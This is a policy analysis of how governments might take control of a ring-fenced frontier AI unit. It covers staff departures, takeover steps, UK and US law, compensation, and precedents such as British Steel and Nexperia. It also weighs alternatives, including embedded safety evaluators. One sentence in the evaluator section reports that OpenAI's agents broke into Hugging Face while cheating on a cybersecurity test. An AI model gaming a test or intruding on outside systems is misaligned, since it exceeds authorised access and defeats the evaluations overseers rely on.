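Google's AI teams lost several of their best-known researchers in the summer of 2026. On 18 June Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini models, announced that he was joining OpenAI. The next day Jumper, best known for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, announced that he was moving to Anthropic. He had also become a key member of Google's AI coding team, according to Roy, Love and Metz in *Nobel prize winner John Jumper to leave Google's DeepMind for Anthropic*. Within days, reports emerged that Jonas Adler, who worked on AI coding, and Alexander Pritzel, who worked on training models, planned to follow him.

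Compute may have contributed to Shazeer's decision to leave. Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reported that he had told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute allocation in favour of another project, and that he left soon afterwards. Outlook Business reported that the capacity went to a DeepMind team in London, to improve collaboration and streamline pretraining. Neither account shows that the cut caused him to leave. A ring-fence wouldn't have prevented the cut, because both projects would probably have been inside the unit.

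The employees who spoke to Nolan gave several reasons for the departures, including aggressive recruitment by rivals, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to own shares in a laboratory before it went public. They also described burnout, and one engineer had long been working 60-hour weeks. The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals* also named the prospect of valuable shares as a likely cause. It cited an analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that DeepMind engineers moved to Anthropic eleven times as often as Anthropic's moved to DeepMind. Part of that gap may reflect how quickly Anthropic was hiring.

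Jeff Dean, who left in August with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, told the New York Times that outside a public company the team could make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

Other staff objected to what the government might do with their work. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned in June over Google's agreement with the Pentagon. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to reconsider the deal. Far more people signed than are known to have resigned, so the number of signatures on a protest letter is a poor guide to how many staff would leave after a takeover.

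One engineer told Nolan that Google gave some staff large retention and equity bonuses. Google's spokespeople said that people regularly move between technology companies and that it remained confident of its position in the market for AI talent. Hassabis said Google had the deepest research bench of any AI laboratory. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported that the company also said Dean's departure and Hassabis's change of role were unconnected.

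The departures show that leading researchers can find similar work quickly, and that a wealthy employer can't always keep them. They are weaker evidence of how staff would respond to a state takeover, because these people left one private company for others while two rivals were preparing to go public. The reports also focus on famous researchers and give no turnover rate for the whole unit. If a crisis led governments to restrict every frontier laboratory, researchers would have fewer places to go.

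### Would staff work for a state-run unit?

jhallard imagines the US government forcing Anthropic to remove restrictions from a model. Staff deliver the new version, but it takes them twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people leave within a month, probably starting with safety researchers, and teams have to reorganise around the gaps. Investors then lose confidence, employees' shares lose value, and those who came for the money leave too. By the end, the government controls a laboratory that is no longer at the frontier.

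The scenario is invented, though the author's experience makes the early steps plausible. A unit that a government had taken from a conglomerate would be less likely to suffer the financial collapse, because it would rely on public money instead of outside investors. But legislators might object to paying researchers millions of dollars each.

Some staff might stay because they agreed with the purpose of the takeover. Turner's resignation suggests that a takeover for military use would drive some safety researchers away, but one meant to contain a dangerous model might appeal to the same people. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has recruited senior staff from DeepMind and OpenAI. It is much smaller than either and doesn't build frontier models, so its hiring shows only that some researchers will take government jobs to do work they believe in.

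Early in 2026, jhallard pointed out that Meta had hired leading researchers on enormous pay packages and still hadn't caught up with the best US laboratories. Nolan reports that by August, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Meta's strongest released model ahead of Google's. High pay may therefore be able to build a capable team, but Meta could also offer its own shares and, as a private employer, was free to set pay.

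Britain nationalised the aircraft engine maker Rolls-Royce in 1971, after the cost of developing its RB211 engine bankrupted it. The company kept enough of its engineers to finish the engine, and Stanley Hooker came out of retirement to lead the technical work. But the alternative was the company's collapse, and few other British firms built large jet engines. By contrast, many of the leading scientists at Los Alamos, the US government laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, returned to universities within months of the war's end in 1945, and its new director had to rebuild the staff. The laboratory recovered and tested the first full-scale hydrogen bomb design in 1952, with several of the wartime scientists helping as consultants.

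AI researchers today are more like the scientists at Los Alamos in 1945, because other employers want them. A weapons laboratory with no domestic rival might have been able to take several years to recover, but an AI unit could fall far behind in that time. jhallard accepts that staff may lose some of this leverage as laboratories automate their research. A government could more easily control a unit that depended on 15 executives and automated systems than one that depended on 200 irreplaceable researchers, although nobody knows how soon laboratories might reach that point.

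The United States owns Los Alamos National Laboratory but pays a contractor to run it, so the scientists work for the contractor instead of the civil service. A government that took over an AI unit could leave the existing company as the employer, which could then keep its foreign staff and pay salaries outside civil service scales.

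## Taking control of the unit alone

If the unit's own company employs its staff, a government can take control by changing who directs that company, without changing thousands of individual employment contracts. The steps below are a design proposal and assume the unit is ring-fenced as described so far, with one holding company, a mostly independent board, its own staff and enforceable contracts for compute.

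### The steps of a takeover

The government would begin with a legal order naming the holding company, the person who will direct it, the moment control passes and the date the order expires. For an American group, a good time for control to pass would be Friday evening in New York, after the stock market closes. The British government took over the steelmaker British Steel outside working hours in July 2026. The minister told the Commons that day that the timing reflected commercial and diplomatic sensitivities and the need to keep the plant running, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026).

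The new controller would then remove the parent's representatives from the board and keep the independent directors, who know the business. That night, it would tell the unit's banks who may sign payments. A bank that isn't sure who is in charge may refuse instructions from both sides, which would leave salaries unpaid.

The unit has to cut off the parent's access to the weights within minutes, because the parent could copy a large model in about half an hour. The unit's security staff would first check that their own administrator accounts work without the parent's identity system, since otherwise they might lock themselves out too. Then they would close the parent's accounts (including those used by automated programs), replace the encryption keys, stop any automatic backup to the parent's storage, and save the access logs as evidence.

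Somebody inside the unit must know about the order before it takes effect. If only the parent's engineers can close the accounts, the government has to warn the parent, and the parent then has time to make copies. A security officer with a clearance, whom the parent can't dismiss, would solve this. Foreign-owned defence contractors in the United States already have such an officer.

The parent would no longer be able to instruct the unit or see its unreleased models and research. It would keep its licensed copies of released models unless the government recalled them. It should also keep receiving the unit's financial figures while it owns the shares, because a listed company must publish audited accounts.

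The service contracts would take effect in the same hour, at prices the two sides had already agreed. The controller would write to staff, telling them who employs them, when they will be paid and whose instructions to follow, and announcing any retention payments. Customers would need to know whether their contracts, prices and data arrangements had changed. Some foreign customers would probably leave anyway, because they wouldn't want another country's government to run a model that reads their documents.

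An independent valuer would set the valuation date before news of the takeover moved the parent's share price. The valuer could take months to reach a figure without delaying the takeover.

At the expiry date, the government would have to return the unit, sell it or keep it. Before a return, the government and the conglomerate would have to settle who owns any model the unit trained with public money, and remove classified material. A sale might only pass the problem to a new owner, since most buyers with enough money are other conglomerates and rival AI developers. If the government kept the unit, it would have to pay for each new generation of chips.

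| Step | What a working ring-fence supplies | What an observer would see if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal order | One company that the order can name | Further orders in the following weeks to add forgotten assets |
| New directors | Independent directors who stay, and bank accounts outside the parent's control | Two sets of managers giving instructions |
| Administrator access and weights | Accounts and keys that the unit holds and has tested | The parent's accounts still logging in, or models going offline |
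| Parent's loss of access | Products with a tested fallback | Search or email features failing on Monday morning |
| Service contracts | Agreed prices, volumes and response times | Longer waits for chips, disputed invoices, notices of termination |
| Notice to staff and customers | Staff and customers who already have contracts with the unit | Contradictory letters from the parent and the unit |
| Valuation | Several years of separate accounts at arm's-length prices | Estimates that differ many times over |
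| Return, sale or retention | An expiry date and rules for handing the unit back | Repeated extensions without a plan |

### What UK law allows

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 seems the obvious law for a British government to use. It lets ministers block or unwind an acquisition that could harm national security, or attach conditions to it. AI is one of the sectors in which many buyers must notify the government in advance. An order under the Act can also appoint someone to run or supervise specified activities.

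But the Act applies only after a "trigger event", when somebody gains control of a company or asset, for example by acquiring more than 25% of a company's votes. It covers events since 12 November 2020, and ministers generally have no more than five years to call one in for review. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the holding company directly above DeepMind Technologies last changed in November 2019. Alphabet's continuing ownership isn't a trigger event, however dangerous a new model turns out to be. Moving a group's AI business into a ring-fenced company might be one, because the Act can cover transfers inside a group, but ministers would still have to show that the transfer caused the risk.

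The government has used the Act to make an owner sell. In November 2022 it ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, to sell at least 86% of a chip factory in Newport, Wales. Nexperia had taken full control of the factory in 2021, which was the trigger event. The American company Vishay completed its purchase of the factory in 2024, without the state ever having run it.

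British banking law goes much further. Under the Banking Act 2009, the Bank of England can transfer a failing bank's shares or property to a buyer or to a temporary "bridge" company, and the Treasury can take the bank into temporary public ownership. In March 2023, the Bank of England sold Silicon Valley Bank's UK subsidiary to HSBC for £1 over a weekend, after the American parent failed. The subsidiary had been only a branch until August 2022, so if the parent had failed a year earlier, there would have been no British company to sell. But the Act would not cover an AI unit inside Alphabet, because it applies only to banks and certain other financial firms that are failing or likely to fail.

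Parliament has recently passed two steel statutes that come closer. The official notes to the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025) explain that ministers could direct a steel company in England, and people associated with it, to use specified assets in a specified way. Parliament passed the Act in one day, Saturday 12 April 2025, when British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, seemed ready to let the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe go out. According to ministerial statements in Parallel Parliament's *All 5 contributions to the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2024-26*, the government deliberately left questions of property rights and public ownership out of the emergency legislation. Jingye kept its shares while the government controlled how the furnaces ran.

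With an AI version of this power, a government could order a conglomerate to keep a model running, switch one off or reserve chips for a military customer. The power would be less useful for directing research, because it is harder for officials to check whether researchers are contributing their best ideas than whether a blast furnace is lit.

The Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 added the power to take ownership. Senedd Cymru's *Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2026), which the Welsh government prepared for the Welsh parliament, summarises the Bill as it stood in June 2026. Many of its clauses follow the Banking Act, and several would suit an AI unit:

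- Ministers may transfer a steel company's shares, or all or part of its property, if they consider this necessary in the public interest. They may also appoint and remove directors and senior managers.
- A transfer takes effect even if a contract requires someone's consent. Ministers can stop a supplier from treating the takeover as a reason to end a contract, and licences continue by default.
- After a share transfer, companies in the former group must supply the services and facilities the business needs to operate effectively, in return for reasonable payment.
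- Ministers may also take property from a connected company, such as another member of the group that owns key assets.
- A court can act against transactions that damaged the business before the takeover.
- Ministers may later transfer the business to someone else or return it to its former owner.

The Lords then gave Parliament more scrutiny of the rules on continued services and enforcement. Westminster Brief records further amendments that make the valuer consider environmental and safety liabilities.

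The power over connected companies would matter a great deal for AI, because ministers could use it to reach chips that a parent had moved to a sister company the week before a takeover. But the duty to keep supplying services is owed only to the business the state has taken, so nothing in the Bill protects the former owner's other companies. The Bill also doesn't cover assets that both sides can hold at once, such as model weights. Ministers couldn't use enforcement regulations to create a criminal offence or a penalty, so enforcement might be too weak against a parent that had deleted an encryption key.

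The definition of a steel company covers any business "consisting of or including" steelmaking or processing. In a debate that Westminster Brief reproduces, a minister accepted that this was broad but thought it very unlikely that the government would use the power on a company mainly engaged in something else. A similar definition of an AI company would cover all of Alphabet, whereas a ring-fencing law needs a definition that covers only the AI unit.

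### British Steel

The government introduced the nationalisation Bill on 14 May 2026, and it became law on 15 July. UK Parliament's *British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations 2026* shows that ministers made the transfer order the same day and that it took effect on 16 July, when they had not yet laid it before Parliament. The minister apologised to the Commons for this.

As its title indicates, the order transferred British Steel's property. The government could therefore choose what to take, and Jingye presumably kept its shares in whatever was left. Ministers would also have to transfer property to take over an AI division that was not ring-fenced, whereas they could take over a ring-fenced unit by transferring its shares.

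Parliament moved quickly, but the owner still had two months' warning. In that time an AI developer could copy its weights thousands of times, which a steel company can't do with a blast furnace. A law for taking over AI units would therefore have to be in force long before the government meant to use it, and ministers would have to avoid naming the target while the Bill went through Parliament.

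Compensation is still in dispute. The minister said British Steel had been losing money for some time, and that regulations in the autumn would appoint an independent valuer, whose figure "could be nil". Jingye claims it returned the business to profit within a year of buying it in 2020, according to *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Jingye called the offer "virtually zero" and opened consultations under the investment treaty between Britain and China. *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (Arnoldi, 2026) reported a further demand from Jingye in late August. In early September, a list of instruments in UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026) contained no compensation scheme.

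The government took British Steel out of a group and kept it operating. But British Steel was already a distinct business with its own plant and workforce, and its owner did not depend on its output in the way a technology conglomerate may depend on its AI unit's models to run a search engine.

### What US law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before others, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. The government used the Act in 2023 to demand information from AI developers. A priority order might secure chips from a cloud company, but lawyers would dispute whether one could force a developer to build a version of a model that it doesn't offer to anyone.

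The Act does not let the president replace a company's directors or take its shares. It originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Most of its remaining provisions also expire unless Congress renews them, so a lawyer would need to check which were in force at the time.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, then freeze property or block transactions in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The Act is the basis for most US sanctions. It could be used to stop a foreign buyer from receiving a model, but it is poorly suited to taking a business from an American parent. Even when the Act applies, it usually freezes property without changing who owns it. The government can confiscate foreign property under the Act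 only in narrow circumstances, such as armed hostilities.

During the Korean War, President Truman tried to seize private companies' plants without a statute. On 8 April 1952, with a strike about to begin, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government, so daily work changed little. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that the president had no power to seize the mills. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes.

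Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion is the usual guide to such cases. Under it, the president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A president who seized an AI unit without a statute would be in one of the two weaker positions, and a court could reverse the takeover within weeks. But by then the government might have seen the weights and the parent might have lost some of its researchers, which a judgment couldn't undo.

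One seizure power is still in force, under the Military Selective Service Act, the conscription law. It lets the president take possession of a plant, mine or other facility whose owner refuses a military order placed under the Act. Congress wrote it for factories that make goods for the armed forces. A government might try to use it on a data centre, but it isn't clear that the armed forces can order a model under the Act. The power also doesn't address the licences, staff and copies of the model involved in taking over an AI unit.

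Congress would therefore need to pass a new law. The Cairo Review finds an early sign of contingency planning in a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, which refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. It adds that the government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel and that President Trump has shown interest in similar stakes in AI developers. The government can buy a minority stake by agreement without any power to seize a company, but such a purchase isn't a takeover.

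### How much the state would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts normally award the market value of what the owner has lost. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so model weights and training methods probably can too.

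A group might lose far more than the market price of its AI unit. Suppose that, in an illustrative case, the group is worth 100 before a takeover. Afterwards, not counting any compensation, what remains is worth 70. A buyer would pay 15 for the unit alone. The owner's loss is:

100 − 70 = 30

Only 15 of this loss is the price of the unit. The other 15 is damage to the businesses the state didn't take. The unit's models may help the group sell search advertising, cloud computing and phones, and a buyer of the unit alone wouldn't get that income. If the government paid 15, the group's shareholders would still lose another 15, which nobody would receive.

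When a government takes part of a piece of land, US courts commonly set compensation by comparing the whole property's value before the taking with the value of what remains. If a new road cuts a farm in two, the farmer can be compensated for the strip under the road and for the fall in value of the fields on either side. Lawyers call compensation for that fall in value severance damages, and English law on compulsory purchase has a similar rule.

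A ring-fence could reduce the damage to the parent's other businesses. If the parent keeps the released models under licence, has tested a fallback and can still buy answers from the unit, those businesses might be worth 82 after the takeover. If the government then also recalled the licensed models, they might fall to 74.

| Illustrative case | Before | After | Total loss | Price of the unit | Damage to the rest |
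|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ring-fence | 100 | 70 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Ring-fence, parent keeps released models | 100 | 82 | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Ring-fence, state recalls those models | 100 | 74 | 26 | 15 | 11 |

Containing a dangerous model would therefore tend to cost the government more than securing a supplier, even with a good ring-fence. The table also leaves out the cost of the ring-fence. If years of paying for duplicate chips and staff had already reduced the group's value from 100 to 98, the owners would lose 16 on the day of the takeover in the second case. They would have borne the other 2 earlier, and courts seldom compensate owners for the ordinary cost of complying with regulation.

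These differences would be enormous for a large group. If 100 stood for $3 trillion, paying 15 would mean $450 billion and paying 30 would mean $900 billion. Few governments could buy such a unit outright at either price. Appointing a manager for six months would cost much less, since the government would owe something closer to rent, plus compensation for any lasting damage.

It is far from certain that a court would apply the land method to a company. Before awarding severance damages, US courts usually ask whether the part taken and the part left had the same owner, lay close together and served a single use. A government that took every share in a ring-fenced company could argue that it had taken one whole property and damaged nothing else. The parent would reply that the unit and its products had operated as a single business. A better ring-fence would strengthen the government's argument,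 which gives a parent a financial reason to resist separation.

Earlier cases differ on whether the government must pay for business lost when it takes control. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a customer lost a valuable contract to buy steel when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output. The Supreme Court awarded the customer nothing, because the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. A parent that lost its supply of models might be treated like that customer, although a law that cancelled its licence would come closer to taking property. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over a laundry in Omaha for several years during the Second World War. Courts usually deny compensation for business that an owner loses when the state takes land, but the Supreme Court held that the company could recover the lost value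 of its customer routes, because the Army had in effect taken over the business. A temporary takeover of an AI unit looks more like *Kimball* than *Omnia*.

Parliament has more freedom to set the valuation method in the UK. The European Convention on Human Rights protects companies' property and requires a fair balance between the interests of the owner and the public, but it doesn't guarantee compensation at full market value. When Britain nationalised the bank Northern Rock in 2008, the law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no government support. The valuer decided the shares were worth nothing, and the shareholders' challenges failed in the English courts and at the European Court of Human Rights. That assumption was easier to defend for a bank that depended on public loans than it would be for a profitable group's AI unit. Britain has no investment treaty with the United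 States like the one Jingye has invoked, so Alphabet would have to rely mainly on the British courts and on pressure from the US government.

### Gazprom Germania

Germany took control of one company in a foreign group in 2022, and gained time by appointing a trustee first. Gazprom Germania, a subsidiary of the Russian gas company Gazprom, traded gas and owned storage sites, including the country's largest, at Rehden. At the end of March, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Gazprom announced that it was giving up the company. The shares passed to a little-known Russian firm, which ordered the company's liquidation. On 4 April the German economy ministry used a foreign trade law to make the federal energy regulator the company's trustee. The regulator could vote the shares and replace the managers, but legal ownership did not change.

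The trusteeship was due to last less than six months. In May Russia imposed sanctions on Gazprom Germania and many of its subsidiaries, cutting off their Russian gas. The company had to buy replacement gas at very high prices to honour its contracts. The German government lent it billions of euros, extended the trusteeship under a newly amended energy security law and renamed the company Securing Energy for Europe, or SEFE. In November 2022 the government became its sole owner. By then its state-backed credit line had reached €13.8 billion, and the government turned €6.3 billion of support into equity.

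SEFE kept supplying its customers and later returned to profit. The government still owned it in 2025, and European state aid conditions require the government to sell most of its stake by the end of 2028. The takeover began with a manager appointed for six months, and it will have lasted more than six years if the sale happens at the deadline.

The German company also owned a large gas supplier in Britain, so whoever controlled the company also controlled the supplier. British authorities wanted the supplier to keep running and had no reason to obstruct the trustee. But the trustee could not replace the Russian gas by giving orders. An AI unit would be in the same position if it relied for chips on a parent beyond the government's reach, and the government might struggle to buy substitutes at any price.

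### Nexperia

The Dutch government's intervention in Nexperia went worse. On 30 September 2025 the economy ministry barred the company for a year from making significant changes to its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff. IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026) reports that the government feared Wingtech would move technology and production to China. Soon afterwards the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for disputes within companies, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

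These measures gave new managers control of the head office within days, but Nexperia assembled and tested many of its chips in China, using wafers (discs that contain unfinished chips) made in Europe. About 70% of its shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, according to the head of its Chinese business in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts.

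In October 2025 Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries stopped following instructions from the Netherlands. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports that Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening bank accounts without permission. Nexperia's European side stopped sending wafers to China. The Dutch company still owned all or nearly all of the subsidiaries' shares, but says it has no control over them. Share ownership and a court order had settled who was in charge in the Netherlands, but the Chinese managers had the plant, the staff and their government's support.

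After talks between the two governments, the Dutch ministry suspended its order in November 2025 and China eased the export restrictions. The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber extended them while it investigated the company. Wingtech sued Nexperia in May for about 8 billion yuan, roughly $1.2 billion. In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries for three years.

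The two halves have been turning into separate businesses. ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026) reports that the head of Nexperia China said in November 2026 that it now had a complete local supply chain, although it was still moving existing products to the new system. He said delivery times for certain parts had fallen from 12–16 weeks to 4–6. He had an obvious interest in reassuring customers, but the Dutch managers also seem to take the split seriously, because they sued Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries in Amsterdam that month for $2 billion, partly for building a competing supply chain.

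The managers had also proposed to divide the company formally. According to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, Wingtech would have kept the Chinese business and a minority stake in the rest, with outside investors taking the majority. Wingtech rejected the plan as an expropriation. More than a year after the takeover, the Dutch managers still did not control the whole company and had not reached a settlement with Wingtech.

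Wingtech was also harmed. Its auditor couldn't verify 57% of the company's assets, most of them held by Nexperia companies that Wingtech could no longer access, and its shares now trade with a warning that the stock exchange may delist them. A takeover law can easily avoid this harm by letting the parent's auditors see the unit's accounts while keeping the parent's managers out of the unit's systems.

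### A British order and the American half

Google DeepMind is divided between countries, much as Nexperia was. A British law could transfer the London company's single share, and many of the researchers are based in Britain. But Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the unit from Mountain View, and Google LLC and Alphabet are American companies.

A British order would bind UK companies, people in the UK and assets there. The 2026 steel legislation can also cover foreign property, but the Welsh memorandum concedes that foreign law may not recognise the transfer. The legislation therefore requires the former owner to help make the transfer effective. Alphabet might refuse, or the US government might forbid it to help. US courts generally don't enforce a foreign government's seizure of property in the United States unless the seizure is consistent with US policy.

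The American half would then need far less rebuilding than Nexperia China did. It would have chips, copies of the weights and the authority to make new versions, and it could close the British unit's accounts on any system it ran. A British government might keep a London research team together and protect services that run on British machines, but it couldn't stop the group from training the next model in the United States.

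Two governments acting together could do much more. Supervisors of international banks already agree in advance which country would lead a rescue, what the others would do and what information they would share. Britain and the United States could make a similar agreement for an AI unit. Both would issue orders that took effect in the same hour, and one controller would run the whole holding company. The agreement would have to settle who could see the weights, who would pay and who could end the takeover. If the United States preferred to leave the unit with Alphabet, Britain would control only the British half.

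## Whether a ring-fence is worth its cost

Even if one government could reach a whole AI unit, a ring-fence would cost the group money every year to prepare for a takeover that might never happen. The government could instead rely on contracts alone, take over or direct the whole group, make the parent sell the unit, or supervise the unit without preparing to take it over.

### Contracts, whole-group control and break-up

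Continuity contracts would require the parent to keep supplying chips, software and data after a takeover, but the unit would remain an internal division. The group would pay mainly for lawyers and planning, and it could keep its shared pool of chips. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that governments ask for similar promises when they support AI companies with public money or compute, including a duty to continue critical public-sector services and escrow for essential model infrastructure. Such contracts could apply from the first hour of a crisis, but the state would still have to find out which people and machines made up the division while the parent's engineers kept running those machines.

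Taking over the whole group requires no such inventory, because one order could name the parent and cover every chip and every copy of the weights that the group holds in that country. The government could also direct the group to switch a model off without taking ownership, much as the 2025 steel legislation let British ministers direct how a plant ran. Such an order may be a better way to stop a dangerous model quickly than taking over the unit alone, because it would also cover the copies that a ring-fence would leave with the parent. But it would be a poor way to secure a long-term supplier, since the existing managers would carry out the orders and could do so slowly. If ministers replaced those managers, they would become responsible for a search engine, an email service and a cloud business.

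In a full break-up, the parent sells the unit or distributes the unit's shares to its shareholders. A later takeover would do little damage to the former parent, which would already be buying models like any other customer. But break-ups are slow. The US government sued AT&T in 1974, and the company didn't give up its local telephone businesses until 1984. An AI unit would also lose its parent's funding, and the parent could immediately start building a replacement unless the law forbade it.

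### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to the company so that they could check whether it followed its own safety practices and report incidents. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, which cites the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. OpenAI was under pressure because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

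In October, Anthropic began giving this access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees can see most of what Anthropic's own risk team sees, except user data, legal material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand.

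OpenAI's scheme is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that evaluators may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment.

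In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied in the same article that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but thought the scheme fell short of Altman's promise.

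Embedded evaluators cost little and may discover a dangerous model long before a minister hears of it. But Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank supervisor's powers come from law. Money can also compromise evaluators. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

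A statute could guarantee evaluators access, fund them independently and let a regulator act on what they find. But a regulator that could only issue orders and fines couldn't run the unit if its owner refused to comply. The assessments at OpenAI also concern how models behave and how good the safeguards are, so an evaluator inside a conglomerate would need a different brief to find out which of the parent's administrators could switch the unit off.

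The table compares the five options. The entries are judgements rather than measurements, and they assume that any necessary statute is already in force.

| Option | Cost in normal times | Speed in a crisis | Damage to other businesses | Scope for evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-fence | High: extra chips, staff and accounts | Hours, if the group has tested the separation | Low if the parent keeps released models, higher if the state recalls them | Moderate: the parent may move frontier work outside the fence |
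| Continuity contracts alone | Low: legal work and planning | Hours if the parent cooperates, months if it doesn't | Low with cooperation, high without it | High: the parent still runs the systems |
| Taking or directing the whole group | Almost none | Hours | High after a takeover, low after a narrow order | Low within the country, though managers may obey slowly |
| Full break-up | Very high at first, and the unit loses its parent's funding | Hours, once the break-up is complete | Very low | High unless the law stops the former parent from building a new unit |
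| Supervision without takeover | Low | Early warning, but no control | Almost none | Depends on how much the company must show |

### What a ring-fence adds

A government's threat to take over an AI unit is more believable if it can take the unit alone. Suppose it orders a group to withdraw a model and threatens a takeover if the group refuses. In the illustrative case of a group worth 100, an unprepared takeover does 15 of damage to the businesses the state doesn't take. If the government values the withdrawal at 10 and would have to pay for the damage, the group can guess that the threat is a bluff. If a ring-fence has reduced the damage to 1, the group has a reason to comply, and the government may never need to carry out the takeover.

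Separation also helps supervisors before any crisis, because they would have one board to question, accounts that show what the unit buys from its parent, and a register of who holds the weights. Skeoch's panel found a similar benefit in British banking. An embedded evaluator would also find a separate company easier to examine than a division that shares staff and systems with the rest of the group.

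Whether this is worth the money depends partly on how likely a takeover is. A rough comparison uses:

expected cost = cost of preparation + (chance of takeover × damage to other businesses)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the ring-fence costs 2 over its lifetime and contracts alone cost 0.5. There is an even chance that the parent will honour the contracts. The damage is 1 if it does and 15 if it doesn't, so the average is 8.

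| Chance of a takeover | No preparation | Contracts alone | Ring-fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 2.05 |
| 15% | 2.25 | 1.70 | 2.15 |
| 30% | 4.50 | 2.90 | 2.30 |

On these figures, doing nothing is the best option if the chance of a takeover is below about 7%, and the ring-fence is best above about 21%. If the parent would honour the contracts three times out of four, the ring-fence would be best only above about 43%. A ring-fence would also help less if the government expected to recall the parent's models, because the damage after a takeover with the ring-fence in place would be 9 instead of 1. The ring-fence would then beat doing nothing only if the chance of a takeover were above one in three.

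Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, and the formula leaves out the benefits to supervisors and the greater force of the threat. It still shows that a ring-fence is hard to justify as insurance against a remote event, and that the case for one depends heavily on how a parent would treat its contracts.

### The Bell Labs argument

An AI unit may be good because it is integrated with its parent company, in which case a ring-fence would damage what it was meant to secure. People who make this argument often cite Bell Labs, the AT&T research arm where the transistor, information theory and the Unix operating system originated. AT&T ran most of the US telephone network and made its own equipment. Its local companies paid it a share of their revenue, which helped fund research, and Bell Labs scientists found difficult problems in the network and could test solutions on it.

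AT&T kept Bell Labs after the 1984 break-up but lost the local phone companies, whose payments had helped fund the laboratory. In 1996 it put most of the laboratory into Lucent, an equipment maker whose sales collapsed a few years later. Bell Labs shrank and now belongs to Nokia. The telecoms crash and new competition also contributed to its decline, so the break-up may not fully explain it.

Bell Labs is stronger evidence against a full break-up than against a ring-fence, because the owner of a ring-fenced unit can keep funding it and buying its work. But a ring-fence could weaken the connection between researchers and products. jhallard describes a cycle in which people choose products built on the best models, and their corrections and preferences become training data for the next model. If the parent kept most of the products, the unit would lose some of that data. The unit might also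 work less closely with the parent's chip designers.

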